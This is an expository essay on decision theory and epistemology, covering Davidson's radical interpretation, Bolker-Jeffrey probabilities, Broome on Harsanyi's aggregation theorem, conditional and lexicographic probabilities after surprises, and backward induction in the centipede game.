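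Donald Davidson wanted to work out what an agent's words mean as well as what she believes and wants. His main essay on the subject, from 1980, is reprinted in *Problems of Rationality* (2004). An agent's choices depend on both her beliefs and her desires, so no single choice reveals either. Likewise, which sentences she accepts depends on both what she believes and what the sentences mean. Ramsey had separated belief from desire by offering wagers, but a wager such as "a coat if it rains, a hat if it doesn't" helps only if we know how she understands it. Davidson thought that we generally find out exactly what people want or believe by interpreting what they say, so decision theory takes for granted much of what an interpreter has to discover.

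His solution was to begin with the agent's preferences about which sentences are true. These preferences are facts about her mind, but the observer can record them without knowing what the sentences mean. Jeffrey's theory suits this purpose better than Ramsey's because the things she ranks can be of any kind, provided that they can be combined with "and", "or" and "not".

The observer therefore has to find these words in her language. Rabinowicz, in *Preference Logic and Radical Interpretation*, describes three attempts by Davidson to show how. In 1978 Davidson proposed to look for "neither … nor", from which one can define all the other logical connectives ("neither p nor p", for example, means "not p"). He assumed that anyone who prefers p to q also prefers not-q to not-p. The commuter is a counterexample, because she prefers rain (3) to a strike (1) but also prefers dry weather (8.67)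 to the trains running (7.75).

Davidson saw that the principle needed restricting, and hoped to apply it only to sentences that are probabilistically independent of each other. But Isaac Levi proved that one can't tell from the ranking which sentences these are. If two sentences are independent under one probability measure that fits the ranking, infinitely many other measures also fit it and make the sentences dependent. The principle can also fail for independent sentences. Suppose someone has a 0.1 chance of a prize worth 10 to her and an independent 0.5 chance of a prize worth 8. She would rather learn that she has won the first prize than the second (an expected value of 14 against 9), and would also rather learn that she has lost the first than the second (4 against 1).

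In 1979 he tried "one or the other but not both", and assumed that the value of the compound sentence must lie between the values of the two sentences it joins. The Swedish philosopher Stig Kanger pointed out to him that it need not. For the commuter, "rain or a strike but not both" is worth 1.4/0.4 = 3.5, more than either rain or a strike, because it excludes the very bad case in which she gets both.

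From 1980 on, Davidson started with "not both", which we can write as ↑. Then p ↑ p means "not p", and q ↑ (q ↑ q) is a tautology, because q and not-q can't both be true. The tautology's value is an average of the values of p and not-p, so they can't both be better than it or both be worse. The observer looks for a connective with this pattern:

- If she prefers p to q ↑ (q ↑ q), she does not prefer p ↑ p to it.
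- If she prefers q ↑ (q ↑ q) to p, she does not prefer it to p ↑ p.
- p ↑ p and q ↑ q are not equally good for every p and q.

The last condition excludes "if … then", since "if p then p" is always a tautology. Rabinowicz shows that "neither … nor" still passes, because reading ↑ that way makes q ↑ (q ↑ q) a contradiction, which the agent doesn't rank at all. He therefore also requires some sentence to rank at least as high as q ↑ (q ↑ q). "Not both" is then the only connective that passes among those that are truth-functional, meaning that the truth or falsity of the parts settles that of the whole. "It is improbable that both" passes too, but it isn't truth-functional.

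The test may also be circular, because it assumes that her preferences obey Jeffrey's theory, which the observer can't check until he has found the connectives. Rabinowicz thinks the observer can guess at a connective and see whether the rest of her preferences then fit the axioms. Davidson similarly expected that an observer who started from a mistake would end up with nothing intelligible.

### Measuring belief and desire

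Once the observer can recognise negations and disjunctions, he can look for probabilities and desirabilities that fit her ranking. To see how values can reveal a probability, take a claim A and its negation. They are incompatible and one of them must be true, so the averaging rule gives

des(T) = P(A)des(A) + [1 − P(A)]des(not-A),

where T is the tautology. Rearranging this gives

P(A) = [des(T) − des(not-A)] / [des(A) − des(not-A)].

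For the commuter, the probability of rain is (6.4 − 8.67)/(3 − 8.67) = 0.4, because the value of her overall prospects lies 40 per cent of the way from the value of dry weather to the value of rain. Elliott gives a similar formula for bets, in which the value of a bet on A replaces des(T), and the values of winning and losing replace des(A) and des(not-A). Nobody has to offer the commuter a bet, because she already faces either a rainy day or a dry one.

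The formula fails when A and not-A are equally desirable, because T then has the same value as both and the result is 0/0. If the commuter doesn't care how a fair coin lands, we can't work out how probable she thinks heads is from the values of heads and tails alone. We can still find it by combining heads with something she does care about. "Heads and rain" is worth 3 and its negation 7.25, so its probability is 0.2. "Heads and dry weather" is worth 8.67 and its negation 5.43, so its probability is 0.3. Adding these gives heads a probability of 0.5. This method doesn't work for a claim to which she gives probability zero, because neither the claim nor anything that implies it appears in the ranking.

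The observer must still work out what her sentences mean. Davidson has him look at which sentences she treats as evidence for others. If he suspects that one sentence means "there is a patter on the roof" and another means "it is raining", the first ought to make the second more probable to her. He must also assume that her beliefs are mostly true and consistent, which is known as the *principle of charity*. Davidson gives more weight to agreement about things that anyone can see than about hidden things, and more to agreement about general laws than about particular cases. Once the observer knows what the sentences mean, the probabilities she gives them are her degrees of belief, and their desirabilities measure how much she wants them to be true.

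### What the ranking leaves open

The formula requires numbers, but the observer sees only a ranking. Bolker proved that many pairs of probabilities and desirabilities usually fit the same ranking. With the commuter's alternative values from the earlier table, the formula gives (6.4 − 7.78)/(3.61 − 7.78) = 0.33 for the probability of rain, instead of 0.4.

This makes no difference to an observer who only wants to predict which propositions she will prefer. The rival pairs agree about her present preferences. They also agree about her preferences after she learns something, because the original ranking already compares "rain and a strike" with "rain and no strike". But the choice between them matters to an observer who wants to learn from her how likely rain is.

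This also matters for Davidson's last step, because the ranking may not determine what she treats as evidence for what. In the original numbers, the probability of a strike is 0.25 given rain and 0.17 given dry weather. If everything is again worth between 0 and 10 to her, we can replace each probability P by P × (0.15V + 0.04), where V is the proposition's desirability, and change the desirabilities to match. The ranking stays the same, but the probability of a strike is now 0.02 given rain and 0.04 given dry weather, so rain has become evidence against a strike.

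This kind of looseness didn't worry Davidson, who compared the different ways of dividing the evidence between meaning and belief to weighing things in grams or in ounces. The comparison doesn't carry over to these probabilities, since changing from grams to ounces never changes which of two objects is heavier. The observer could appeal to charity and reject probabilities that would make her beliefs strange, but he would then be relying partly on his own opinions to measure hers.

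Both ways to make the probabilities unique have a drawback for the observer. One assumes that the agent's values are unlimited in both directions, which no finite number of observed preferences could confirm. The other, Joyce's, adds her judgements about which of two claims is more probable. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* counts his generalisation of Bolker's theorem alongside the original as a foundation for Jeffrey's kind of decision theory. An interpreter could record these comparisons of probability between sentences he doesn't understand, as he does with preferences, but they are a second kind of evidence.

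Rabinowicz has a more basic objection to using Bolker's theorem for a language. The theorem requires an algebra that is both complete and atomless, but a language has at most countably many sentences, and no countable algebra is both. If the language can express only finitely many different claims, some consistent claims have no stronger consistent claim, so the algebra has atoms. If it can express infinitely many, some infinite collections of claims have no sentence for their disjunction, so the algebra is incomplete. Rabinowicz concludes that a full reconstruction is impossible. An approximate one might be good enough, but someone would have to prove that the theorem still approximately holds for a rich language, and he finds it surprising that Davidson never discussed this.

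### Combining several people's preferences

Suppose the observer has studied several people and wants to know what would be best for them as a group. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about this in 1955. It assumes that each person's preferences and the group's preferences obey expected utility theory, and that together they satisfy the *Pareto condition*. Under this condition, the group is indifferent between two options whenever everybody is, and it prefers A to B whenever someone does and nobody prefers B to A. The group's utility is then the sum of the individual utilities, measured on suitable scales.

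Broome investigated whether the theorem holds in Bolker and Jeffrey's theory. Part of it does under a mild assumption, which is that for each person there is some proposition that is better or worse than the tautology for her and exactly as good as the tautology for everyone else. Set the value of the tautology at 0 for everyone, and let W again be probability times desirability. For *h* people, Broome proves that

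W_group(A) = e₁W₁(A) + … + e_hW_h(A),

where the weights e₁ to e_h are positive. To turn W into a desirability we have to divide by a probability. If everyone shares one probability measure with the group, we can divide the whole equation by P(A), and the desirabilities add up as Harsanyi's theorem requires. If they divide by different probabilities, the sum breaks down.

We might hope that the Pareto condition would force the probabilities to agree. Broome has a counterexample with two people, which we can describe by four cases:

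| Case | Probability for both people | Value to Ann | Value to Bob | Group's probability | Group's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 1 | −1 | 3/8 | 0 |

(The names are added here. Each case is really a quarter of the interval from 0 to 1, because Bolker's propositions must be endlessly divisible.)

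The group's ranking obeys Bolker's axioms and the Pareto condition, but it implies that case 4 is three times as probable as case 2, while Ann and Bob both think them equally likely. "Case 1 or 2" is worth −1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, and the group values it at −2/3. "Case 1 or 4" is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Bob, and the group values it at −2/5. So Ann's losses count for more than Bob's. But Bob's gains count for more than Ann's, since the group values "case 3 or 4", which is worth 1 to Ann and 0 to Bob, at 2/5, and "case 2 or 3", which is worth 0 to Ann and 1 to Bob, at 2/3. No weighted sum of Ann's and Bob's values could give these results, and Broome shows that changing the scales doesn't help.

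He rules out such cases with two stronger assumptions. The first is that everyone's values are unlimited in both directions. The second is that, for any person and any proposition, there is another proposition that this person values equally and that everyone else values the same as the tautology.

A row of numbers can represent each proposition, listing everyone's probability for it and everyone's W. If a proposition has enormous value to Ann and is neutral for everyone else, it can contribute a given amount to Ann's W even if its probability is tiny. By taking ever more extreme propositions of this kind, both good and bad, Broome obtains a limiting row for each person that contains value for that person but only zero probabilities. The Pareto condition implies that every proposition's row is a combination of these limiting rows and the tautology's row. The probabilities in every row therefore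 come from the tautology, to which everyone gives probability 1, so everyone must agree on the probability of each proposition.

Neither assumption is enough without the other. In the table, values are limited. In another of Broome's examples, they are unlimited, but the two people disagree about probabilities, and no group ranking could be a sum of their values. He considers both assumptions hard to accept. Nearly everyone ranks nuclear war near the bottom, but the second assumption requires something that is just as bad for one person and to which everyone else is indifferent. He writes that supposing everyone's values are unlimited is "asking for a large coincidence".

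Broome had expected the freedom to choose among different scales to make a sum easier to find, but it made the theorem harder to prove. He suspects that Harsanyi's theorem works in other theories partly because they require preferences about causally impossible gambles. If so, Jeffrey's decision to leave such gambles out makes it harder to combine people's preferences, as well as to infer their beliefs.

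### Can preferences settle what someone believes?

So far we have assumed that if some probabilities and values fit a person's preferences, they describe her mind. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue that a representation theorem gives us no reason to think so. The theorem shows only that we can represent her as having those probabilities and values, just as we can represent a cash machine as a tireless bank teller.

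Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes, whose preferences satisfy every axiom, is hit on the head. He acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty, but his preferences stay the same. He is now confident that a certain plan would endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her to be in danger, yet he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities. Ruling out such a state of mind would require a further claim about psychology, which the theorem doesn't supply. Meacham and Weisberg think everyday psychology is evidence against a very tight connection between people's preferences and their beliefs and desires. Beliefs interact with fear and anger as well as with preference, and many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would still leave the room rather than brush one off a desk.

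Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek had already raised a related problem in 2007, using the example of a Zen monk who is indifferent among all things. Looking across a valley, he believes the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2. In Jeffrey's theory, every proposition has the same desirability for him, so the formula always gives 0/0, and any probability measure fits his ranking.

Elliott accepts that the monk's actual preferences don't determine his beliefs. He also thinks it would be pointless to insist that such a monk is impossible, because people with ordinary preferences can raise the same problem. For example, two different probabilities of rain fit the commuter's ranking. But Elliott denies that this defeats the idea of explaining belief through preference. He thinks we should also consider what preferences a person's beliefs would produce if she wanted different things.

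Lewis had made a similar suggestion, to consider how the person's preferences would change as they learned more. This doesn't help with the monk, who would remain indifferent whatever he learned. Elliott instead holds the beliefs fixed and varies the desires. Suppose one person gives p a probability of 0.6 and another gives it a different probability, and both value one outcome at 1, another at 0 and a third at 0.6. The first person is indifferent between the third outcome and a bet that yields the best outcome if p is true and the worst if it is false. The second person isn't. So if two people differ in their beliefs, there are some desires that would make their preferences differ if they both had them.

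The same method can distinguish between the rival probabilities in Jeffrey's theory. If the commuter stopped caring about the weather and the trains and cared only about the coin toss, rain would be as desirable as the tautology, and her ranking would determine the probability of rain. That probability would be 0.40 if the original probabilities describe her beliefs and 0.33 if the alternative ones do.

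Elliott can also account for Holmes, because he takes a belief to be a state that normally plays a certain part in producing preferences, and a blow to the head can stop it from doing so. He agrees with his critics that beliefs have other roles, such as responding to evidence, but thinks their effect on preference matters most. If a child has overwhelming evidence that there is no werewolf in the closet but acts as if there were one, we say that he believes in the werewolf.

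This seems a good defence of a claim about what beliefs are, but it is much less useful for discovering what someone believes. Elliott explicitly sets aside the question of how to determine degrees of belief by observing choices. His example is a robot with see-through parts and separate compartments for beliefs and desires. Its designers have told us which decision theory it follows, and we can work out what it would prefer if one compartment changed and the other did not. Someone observing the commuter would have to wait for her desires to change and hope that her beliefs stayed the same.

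## Probabilities conditional on events of probability zero (1955–1991)

If the commuter is certain that there will be no strike, an observer cannot infer what she would do in one from either Savage's ranking or Jeffrey's. Both theories weight each event A that might happen in a strike E by the usual conditional probability, P(A and E)/P(E), which is undefined when P(E) = 0.

If she gives a strike probability zero, the ratio that defines conditional probability is 0/0, and every number x satisfies 0 = x × 0. Her present probabilities are therefore consistent with any opinion about what a strike would be like, so if she has such an opinion, we have to record it separately.

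To see how, we can reduce her problem to three worlds, with new made-up values:

| Plan | No strike | Strike, buses run | Strike, no buses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train; wait for a bus if there is a strike | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Train; walk if there is a strike | 10 | 3 | 3 |

Her probabilities for the three worlds are (1, 0, 0). In a strike, she should wait if she thinks the buses are more likely than not to be running, and walk if she thinks they are less likely than not to be.

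### Conditional probability as the basic notion

One remedy is to start with conditional probabilities instead of deriving them from unconditional ones. According to Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, Karl Popper in 1934 and Bruno de Finetti in 1936 were the first to do this formally, and the usual axioms are essentially those that the Hungarian mathematician Alfréd Rényi published in 1955. Yang and Brandenburger (2026) explain in *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* that Rényi was working on a different problem, how to make sense of the unbounded measures that appear in statistics, physics and number theory. For example, no probability measure makes all whole numbers equally likely, because any positive probability, repeated often enough, adds up to more than 1. But if we know that a number is between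 1 and 10, we can still give each of the ten a probability of 1/10.

A *conditional probability system* assigns a probability μ(A|E) to each proposition A given each event E that the agent might learn. It must obey three axioms:

- μ(E|E) = 1.
- For any fixed E, the probabilities of incompatible propositions add up.
- If A lies inside B and B lies inside C, then μ(A|C) = μ(A|B) × μ(B|C).

The last is the *chain rule*. If C is the set of all worlds and B has positive probability, we can divide by μ(B|C) to get the usual formula for conditional probability. If B has probability zero, the chain rule puts no restriction on μ(A|B), but μ(A|B) is still defined.

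The chain rule also applies inside a disbelieved event. If the commuter thinks that in a strike the buses would run with probability 2/3, and that if they ran she would get a seat with probability 1/4, she must think that in a strike she would get a seat on a bus with probability 1/6.

With three worlds, she could learn seven events, and her prior determines what she must believe after all but one of them. If she learns which world is actual, she is certain of it. If she learns only that one of the two strike worlds is not actual, the chain rule requires her to remain certain that there is no strike. The exception is learning only that there is a strike, after which she may give the buses any probability.

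We also have to decide which events an agent could learn. Popper's version requires, among other things, that if she could learn an event, she could also learn any weaker one. Halpern shows what can happen without this requirement. Suppose there are four worlds, and the agent can learn only that the actual world is in a particular pair. She thinks world 3 is twice as probable as world 1, world 1 as probable as world 2, world 2 twice as probable as world 4, and world 4 as probable as world 3. Together, these opinions imply that world 3 is four times as probable as itself. They still satisfy the axioms, because no pair lies inside another and so the chain rule never applies. If we add the set of all four worlds to the events she could learn, the chain rule excludes these opinions.

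### Letting a small probability shrink

The economist Roger Myerson brought conditional probability systems into game theory. In *Multistage Games with Communication* (1986), he studied games in which a mediator passes messages between players, and used these systems to require that no player could expect to gain by manipulating reports or actions, even after events of probability zero.

He also showed where such systems can come from. As Yang and Brandenburger report his theorem, if there are finitely many worlds and the agent could learn any event except the contradiction, every conditional probability system is the limit of a sequence of ordinary probability measures that give every world a positive probability. For the commuter, we can take the measures

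(1 − 1/n, 2/(3n), 1/(3n))

for n = 2, 3, 4 and so on. The probability of a strike is 1/n, which shrinks to zero, but given a strike the probability that the buses run is always 2/3. If we swap the last two numbers, it is always 1/3. Both sequences approach the same prior, (1, 0, 0), which is why letting the probability of a strike shrink didn't settle her choice earlier. A conditional probability system keeps the limits of the conditional probabilities, which are lost if we keep only the limit of the prior.

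The probabilities can also shrink at different speeds. With (1 − 1/n − 1/n², 1/n, 1/n²), the probability that the buses run given a strike approaches 1 as n grows. In the limit, the commuter is certain that there will be no strike and that the buses would run if there were one. She could still have a view about what to do if she were wrong about both.

### An ordered list of measures

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1991), in *Lexicographic Probabilities and Choice Under Uncertainty*, wanted to derive beliefs about disbelieved events from a single ranking of acts, as Savage had derived ordinary probabilities. They also wanted the ranking to be *admissible*, meaning that the agent prefers one act to another if it is at least as good in every world and better in some world. Savage's theory doesn't guarantee this, which is why his commuter could be indifferent to throwing a month's salary into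 the river if there is a strike. Giving every world a positive probability would guarantee it, but Blume and colleagues considered this too restrictive, since a theory of games should allow a player to be certain of what another will do.

They began with Anscombe and Aumann's version of Savage's theory, in which an act may assign a world a lottery with known chances instead of a definite consequence, so acts can be mixed. They weakened the *continuity* axiom, also known as the Archimedean axiom. Under this axiom, if an agent prefers x to y and y to z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y and another is worse. So however bad z is, a mixture that gives x with a small enough chance of z instead is still better than y.

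Suppose the commuter prefers the plan with waiting to the plan with walking, but only because of what would happen in a strike. Let z be a plan that also has her wait in a strike but makes an ordinary day worth 9 instead of 10. She ranks z last. If we replace the plan with waiting by a mixture that gives z a one-in-a-thousand chance, an ordinary day is worth 9.999 on average, less than the 10 she gets from the plan with walking. Since she is certain that the day will be ordinary, she prefers the plan with walking to every such mixture, however small the chance of z, which violates continuity.

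Blume and colleagues require continuity only when the acts differ in a single world. They prove that the agent then ranks acts as if she had a *lexicographic probability system*, an ordered list of probability measures p₁, …, p_K, together with one utility function u. For each act f she works out a list of expected utilities,

(Σ p₁(s)u(f(s)), …, Σ p_K(s)u(f(s))),

and compares lists in the way that we put words in alphabetical order. The act with the higher first number is better, whatever the later numbers are. If the first numbers are equal she compares the second numbers, and so on. She never needs more measures than there are worlds, and with only one measure we are back to ordinary expected utility.

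Let the commuter's first measure be (1, 0, 0) and her second (0, 2/3, 1/3). By the first measure, both plans are worth 10. By the second, waiting is worth 2/3 × 6 + 1/3 × 0 = 4 and walking is worth 3. Since (10, 4) beats (10, 3), she plans to wait. A second commuter has the same first measure, but her second is (0, 1/3, 2/3). By that measure, waiting is worth 2 and walking is still worth 3, so she plans to walk. The two women have the same prior beliefs but would act differently in a strike, though neither is willing to throw her salary into the river.

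### Disbelieved but not null

In this theory an event is null in Savage's sense only if every measure in the list gives it probability zero. Blume and colleagues illustrate this with a die that can land on a face, an edge or a corner. The first measure gives each of the six faces probability 1/6, and the second gives each of the twelve edges 1/12. Suppose one bet pays v dollars if the die lands on a particular face, and another pays one dollar if it lands on a different face or on any edge. The agent prefers the first bet if v is above 1 and the second if v is below 1. If v is exactly 1, the edges break the tie in favor of the second, so no value of v makes her indifferent.

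The corners are null in this example, but they would not be if we added a third measure that gives each of the eight corners probability 1/8. Blume and colleagues rule out null worlds by strengthening another axiom to require that the agent rank prizes in the same order in every world, including those she disbelieves. Every world then has positive probability in at least one measure. This distinguishes disbelieved events from impossible ones, which was not possible under Savage's definition.

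The continuity axiom prevented this. Asheim and Søvik (2003), in *The semantics of preference-based belief operators*, point out that restoring full continuity makes any world that the agent considers infinitely less likely than another null again. They also show that an observer can infer some of an agent's beliefs even when her preferences are incomplete. For example, she may be unable to say how likely the buses would be to run in a strike, but the observer can still infer from her ranking that she considers both strike worlds infinitely less likely than a normal day.

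To find the commuter's beliefs given an event, we drop every measure that gives the event probability zero and apply the usual formula to the rest. Given a strike, only her second measure remains. Blume and colleagues prove that the result matches her conditional preferences, which Savage defined by comparing acts that agree outside the event. Savage's definition therefore works for disbelieved events if we give up continuity.

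An observer can therefore discover from her present ranking that she would wait in a strike, and can measure how likely she thinks the buses would be to run. He replaces walking with something that would be worth w to her in any strike and looks for the w that makes her indifferent to waiting. She is indifferent at w = 4, so her probability of buses given a strike is 4/6 = 2/3. He can't recover the whole second measure. If we replace it with an equal mixture of the two measures, (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), her ranking stays the same, because the first measure can't separate acts that it already ties. The mixture also gives the same probability of buses given a strike, (1/3)/(1/2) = 2/3.

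But this works only if the plans are exactly equally good on an ordinary day. If waiting in a strike meant buying a bus pass in advance for a penny, both commuters would plan to walk. The observer would learn that neither will pay anything to prepare for a strike, but not what either would do in one. Such ties are rare because real plans that differ in a strike are nearly always slightly better or worse than each other on other days too.

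According to Blume and colleagues, Myerson had avoided this problem by assuming that the agent has a separate preference ranking for each event, in addition to her overall ranking. She can then be indifferent between the two plans today and still prefer waiting given a strike. No list of measures can describe her, because the second measure would already break the tie today. Myerson's approach seems a more natural description of someone who sees no point in planning for a strike, but her present choices no longer reveal what she would do in one, so an observer needs some other way to learn her ranking given a strike.

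### What a list can record and a conditional system can't

The commuter's two measures don't overlap, since no world has positive probability in both. Blume and colleagues show that we can then read the second measure as what she would believe if she learned that the first was mistaken. With finitely many worlds, lists of non-overlapping measures correspond one to one with conditional probability systems. Blume and colleagues stated this without proof, and Halpern credits Peter Hammond with a careful proof in 1994.

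If the measures overlap, a list can express more than a conditional probability system can. Take a coin that may land heads, tails or on its edge, with first measure (1/2, 1/2, 0) and second measure (1/2, 0, 1/2). This agent prefers a bet on heads to an equal bet on tails, but switches if we raise the prize for tails by any amount. Heads is more likely than tails, but by less than any positive number. Given that the coin doesn't land on its edge, a conditional probability system must give heads and tails either equal probabilities or probabilities that differ by a definite amount.

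Oddly, overlap also means that the agent considers heads and tails each infinitely more likely than the edge, but does not consider "heads or tails" infinitely more likely than the edge. She prefers a bet that pays 2 on heads to one that pays 1 on either heads or tails. If the second bet also pays 2 when the coin lands on its edge, she prefers the second bet. The edge can reverse her preference because the original bets were tied under the first measure.

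We could remove the overlap by distinguishing heads from an honest toss from heads from a rigged toss, and moving the rigged kind to the second measure. Blume and colleagues reject this as a general solution. If nobody can tell the two kinds apart, nobody can bet on one against the other, so we can't infer their separate probabilities from the agent's ranking. Lee (2012), in *Non-Redundant Borel Space of Lexicographic Expected Utility Preferences*, raises a similar worry about interpreting lists as conditional beliefs when the set of worlds contains redundancies. The problem is acute when the worlds include another person's beliefs, since uncountably many lists can represent the same preferences.

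### Infinitesimal probabilities

A third approach keeps a single probability measure but allows it to take *infinitesimal* values, which are greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Let ε be one of these. The commuter's probabilities become

(1 − ε, 2ε/3, ε/3).

The usual formula now works, because the probability of a strike is ε and we can divide by it. The probability of buses given a strike is (2ε/3)/ε = 2/3. The plan with waiting is worth 10(1 − ε) + 4ε = 10 − 6ε and the plan with walking is worth 10 − 7ε, so she prefers the plan with waiting. The difference, ε, is smaller than any positive real number, so she still won't pay a penny to have that plan instead of the other.

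Blume and colleagues prove that the axioms that give every world positive probability in at least one measure in a list are also equivalent to a representation of this kind. Halpern turns a list into a single measure by multiplying the second measure by an infinitesimal ε, the third by ε² and so on, giving the remaining weight to the first, and adding them up. With finitely many worlds, lists and infinitesimal measures correspond exactly if we count any two that rank all acts alike as the same.

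Infinitesimals can make distinctions that preferences don't reveal. Suppose the commuter gives a strike and a flood the same infinitesimal probability ε. If she gives both happening together probability ε², the product of the two, they are independent. If she gives it ε³, a flood is less likely given a strike than otherwise. Halpern shows that she ranks all acts the same way in either case, so an observer couldn't tell from her choices whether she thinks the two are independent. He therefore also defines *approximate* independence, which ignores infinitesimal differences.

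With infinitely many worlds, infinitesimals can also describe preferences that lists of measures can't. Suppose someone picks a whole number at random and the agent regards all numbers as equally likely. She would rather bet on two numbers than on one, and would rather bet on "any number but 7" than on "any number but 7 or 8". If each number has probability ε, the last two bets have probabilities 1 − ε and 1 − 2ε. A conditional probability system gives both of them probability 1, although, conditional on any finite set containing three given numbers, it does make two of them more likely than the third. A list of measures can't describe her preferences because the first measure to give any number a positive probability would have to give every number that same probability, which is impossible.

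In 1994 Vann McGee proved a version of the correspondence between conditional probability systems and infinitesimal measures, and concluded that the two approaches "amount to the same thing". Halpern disagrees, because the correspondence treats two infinitesimal measures as the same if their conditional probabilities differ only by infinitesimals, and such differences can determine which bet is better, as they do with the coin. He is right if we use the measures to rank acts. But Asheim and Perea showed in 2005, as Halpern notes, that even with finitely many worlds, conditional probability systems can represent some conditional preferences that neither lists nor infinitesimals can.

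Weakening continuity also has a drawback, because it allows an agent to prefer one bet to another at every step of a sequence of beliefs and reverse her preference in the limit. For example, the commuter refuses the bus pass at every positive price but takes it when it is free. Halpern observes that continuity is vital in proving that games have equilibria, although he knows of no proof that would fail because of exactly this kind of jump.

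### Agreement after a surprise

Yang and Brandenburger use conditional probability systems to re-examine a theorem that Robert Aumann proved in 1976. Aumann showed that if two people start with the same prior and then learn different things, the probabilities they now give to some claim must be equal if those probabilities are *common knowledge*. This means that both people know the probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on.

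Our two commuters show why Aumann's theorem can't simply be extended to surprises. They have the same prior, (1, 0, 0). After a loudspeaker at the station announces a strike, they tell each other how likely they think the buses are to be running. One says 2/3 and the other says 1/3. Their disagreement is common knowledge, and neither has made a mistake. The theorem doesn't cover them because both gave the announcement probability zero.

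Yang and Brandenburger replace the common prior with *local consistency*. Among the events that both people could learn, take the smallest one that includes the actual world. Given this event, the two must have the same probabilities. The commuters violate the condition, because they could both learn that there is a strike and they differ about what follows from it. If local consistency holds and the two probabilities are common knowledge, they must be equal. To see why, call the smallest shared event H. It consists of smaller events that Alice might learn, and since her probability for the claim is common knowledge, it has the same value q given each of them. If these smaller events don't overlap, the chain rule gives

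μ(claim|H) = Σ μ(piece|H) × q = q,

even if some pieces have probability zero given H. (Yang and Brandenburger extend this to pieces that overlap.) The same reasoning applies to Bob, and given H they have the same probabilities, so their values of q are equal.

Their main theorem replaces common knowledge with common certainty, where certainty means probability 1. This is harder, because people can be certain of falsehoods. One of their examples has four worlds, a, b, c and d, and Alice and Bob both start out certain of d. In world b, Alice learns "b or c" and becomes certain of b, while Bob learns "a, b or c" and becomes certain of c. Each is certain of what the other believes, certain that the other is certain of it, and so on, but Alice gives b probability 1 and Bob gives it probability 0.

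To exclude such cases, they add two conditions. Each person must be certain of her own probabilities, and if learning an event would make her certain of some part of it, that part must also be an event she could learn. They show how to add the missing events in finitely many steps. In the example, "b or c" becomes an event that Bob could learn too. This reveals a conflict, because given that event he is certain of c while Alice is certain of b. Local consistency must therefore hold after the missing events are added.

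The condition about parts is stronger than it may look. The commuter is certain from the start that either there is no strike or the buses run in it, so she must be able to learn this. She must also be able to learn that there is a strike. Yang and Brandenburger assume that if she could learn each of two compatible events, she could learn both together, so she could learn that there is a strike with buses. By the same argument, she could learn that there is a strike without buses. In any strike she would then learn whether the buses were running, and she would have no use for the probability of 2/3. The same happens to anyone who learns something to which she gave probability zero.

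Yang and Brandenburger give an example meant to show that their conditions allow probabilities between 0 and 1. Alice starts out certain of "a or b" and Bob of "c or d", but given "a or b", each assigns probability 1/2 to a. However, Bob's beliefs don't meet the condition about parts, because he is certain from the start of "a, c or d", which isn't among the events he could learn. The example still fits the theorem about common knowledge, which doesn't need that condition. If Alice and Bob learn "a or b", they agree about a, although their priors didn't overlap.

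## Predicting what another player would do after a surprise (1981–2002)

What the commuter thinks about buses in a strike has no effect on whether the drivers strike. But in a game, what Bob would do if Ann made an unexpected move can be her reason for not making it. Bonanno (2020), in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, quotes the game theorist Robert Aumann as saying that in a game "you must consider what other people would do if you did something different". Ann may therefore have to predict what Bob would do in a situation he is certain will never arise, and his choice would depend on what he then came to believe about her.

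### Backward induction in the centipede game

We can draw a game as a *tree*. Each fork is a player's turn, each branch is a move she could make, and each path through the tree ends in a payoff for every player. A *strategy* specifies a move for every turn a player might have, including turns that her own earlier moves would prevent. It resembles one of Savage's acts, except that its outcome depends on the other players' choices instead of the weather.

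The economist Robert Rosenthal introduced the *centipede game* in 1981. *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002) uses a four-move version in which two players, here called Ann and Bob, take turns choosing whether to stop or continue. The game ends when one of them stops.

| Move | Player | Ann's payoff if the game stops here | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
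| 1 | Ann | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Bob | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | Ann | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | Bob | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | – | 5 | 3 |

*Backward induction* solves such a game starting from the last move. At move 4, Bob would stop and take 4 instead of 3. Ann can predict this, so at move 3 she would stop and take 3 instead of 2. Bob can predict that, so at move 2 he would stop and take 2 instead of 1. Ann therefore stops at move 1. She gets 1 and Bob gets nothing, although both would have done better if the game had reached move 3.

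The argument relies on what the players would do at three moves they never reach. Ann stops because Bob would stop at move 2, and he would stop because he would expect her to stop at move 3. But if Bob ever had a turn, Ann would already have continued, which the argument rules out, and it isn't obvious why he should still trust the argument to predict her next move.

### Aumann and Stalnaker on common knowledge of rationality

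A player is *rational* if she chooses what is best for her given her beliefs. Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, they reach the backward-induction outcome. The theorem covers games of *perfect information*, in which players move one at a time and see all earlier moves. Aumann assumed payoffs for which backward induction gives a single answer. According to *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022), it is enough to assume no relevant ties, meaning roughly that a player is never indifferent between endings when her own move decides between them.

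In the centipede game, the proof follows backward induction. Bob is rational at move 4, so he would stop there. Ann knows this and is rational at move 3, so she would stop there. Bob knows that she knows it, and the reasoning continues in this way back to move 1. Each step uses one more layer of common knowledge and assumes that players would be rational even at turns they know they won't have.

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker objected in 1996, and again in 1998, that this leaves out what players would believe after a surprise. In *Belief revision in games* (1998), he holds that whether a player's choice is rational depends on both her beliefs and her policy for revising them. Suppose Bob is certain at the start that Ann is rational and will stop at move 1, but she continues. He may now doubt that she is rational. If he continues at move 2, he gets 1 if she stops at move 3 and 4 if she continues,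 because he would then stop at move 4. If he thinks she will continue with probability *r*, his expected payoff from continuing is 4*r* + (1 − *r*), which is more than the 2 he gets by stopping if *r* is above 1/3.

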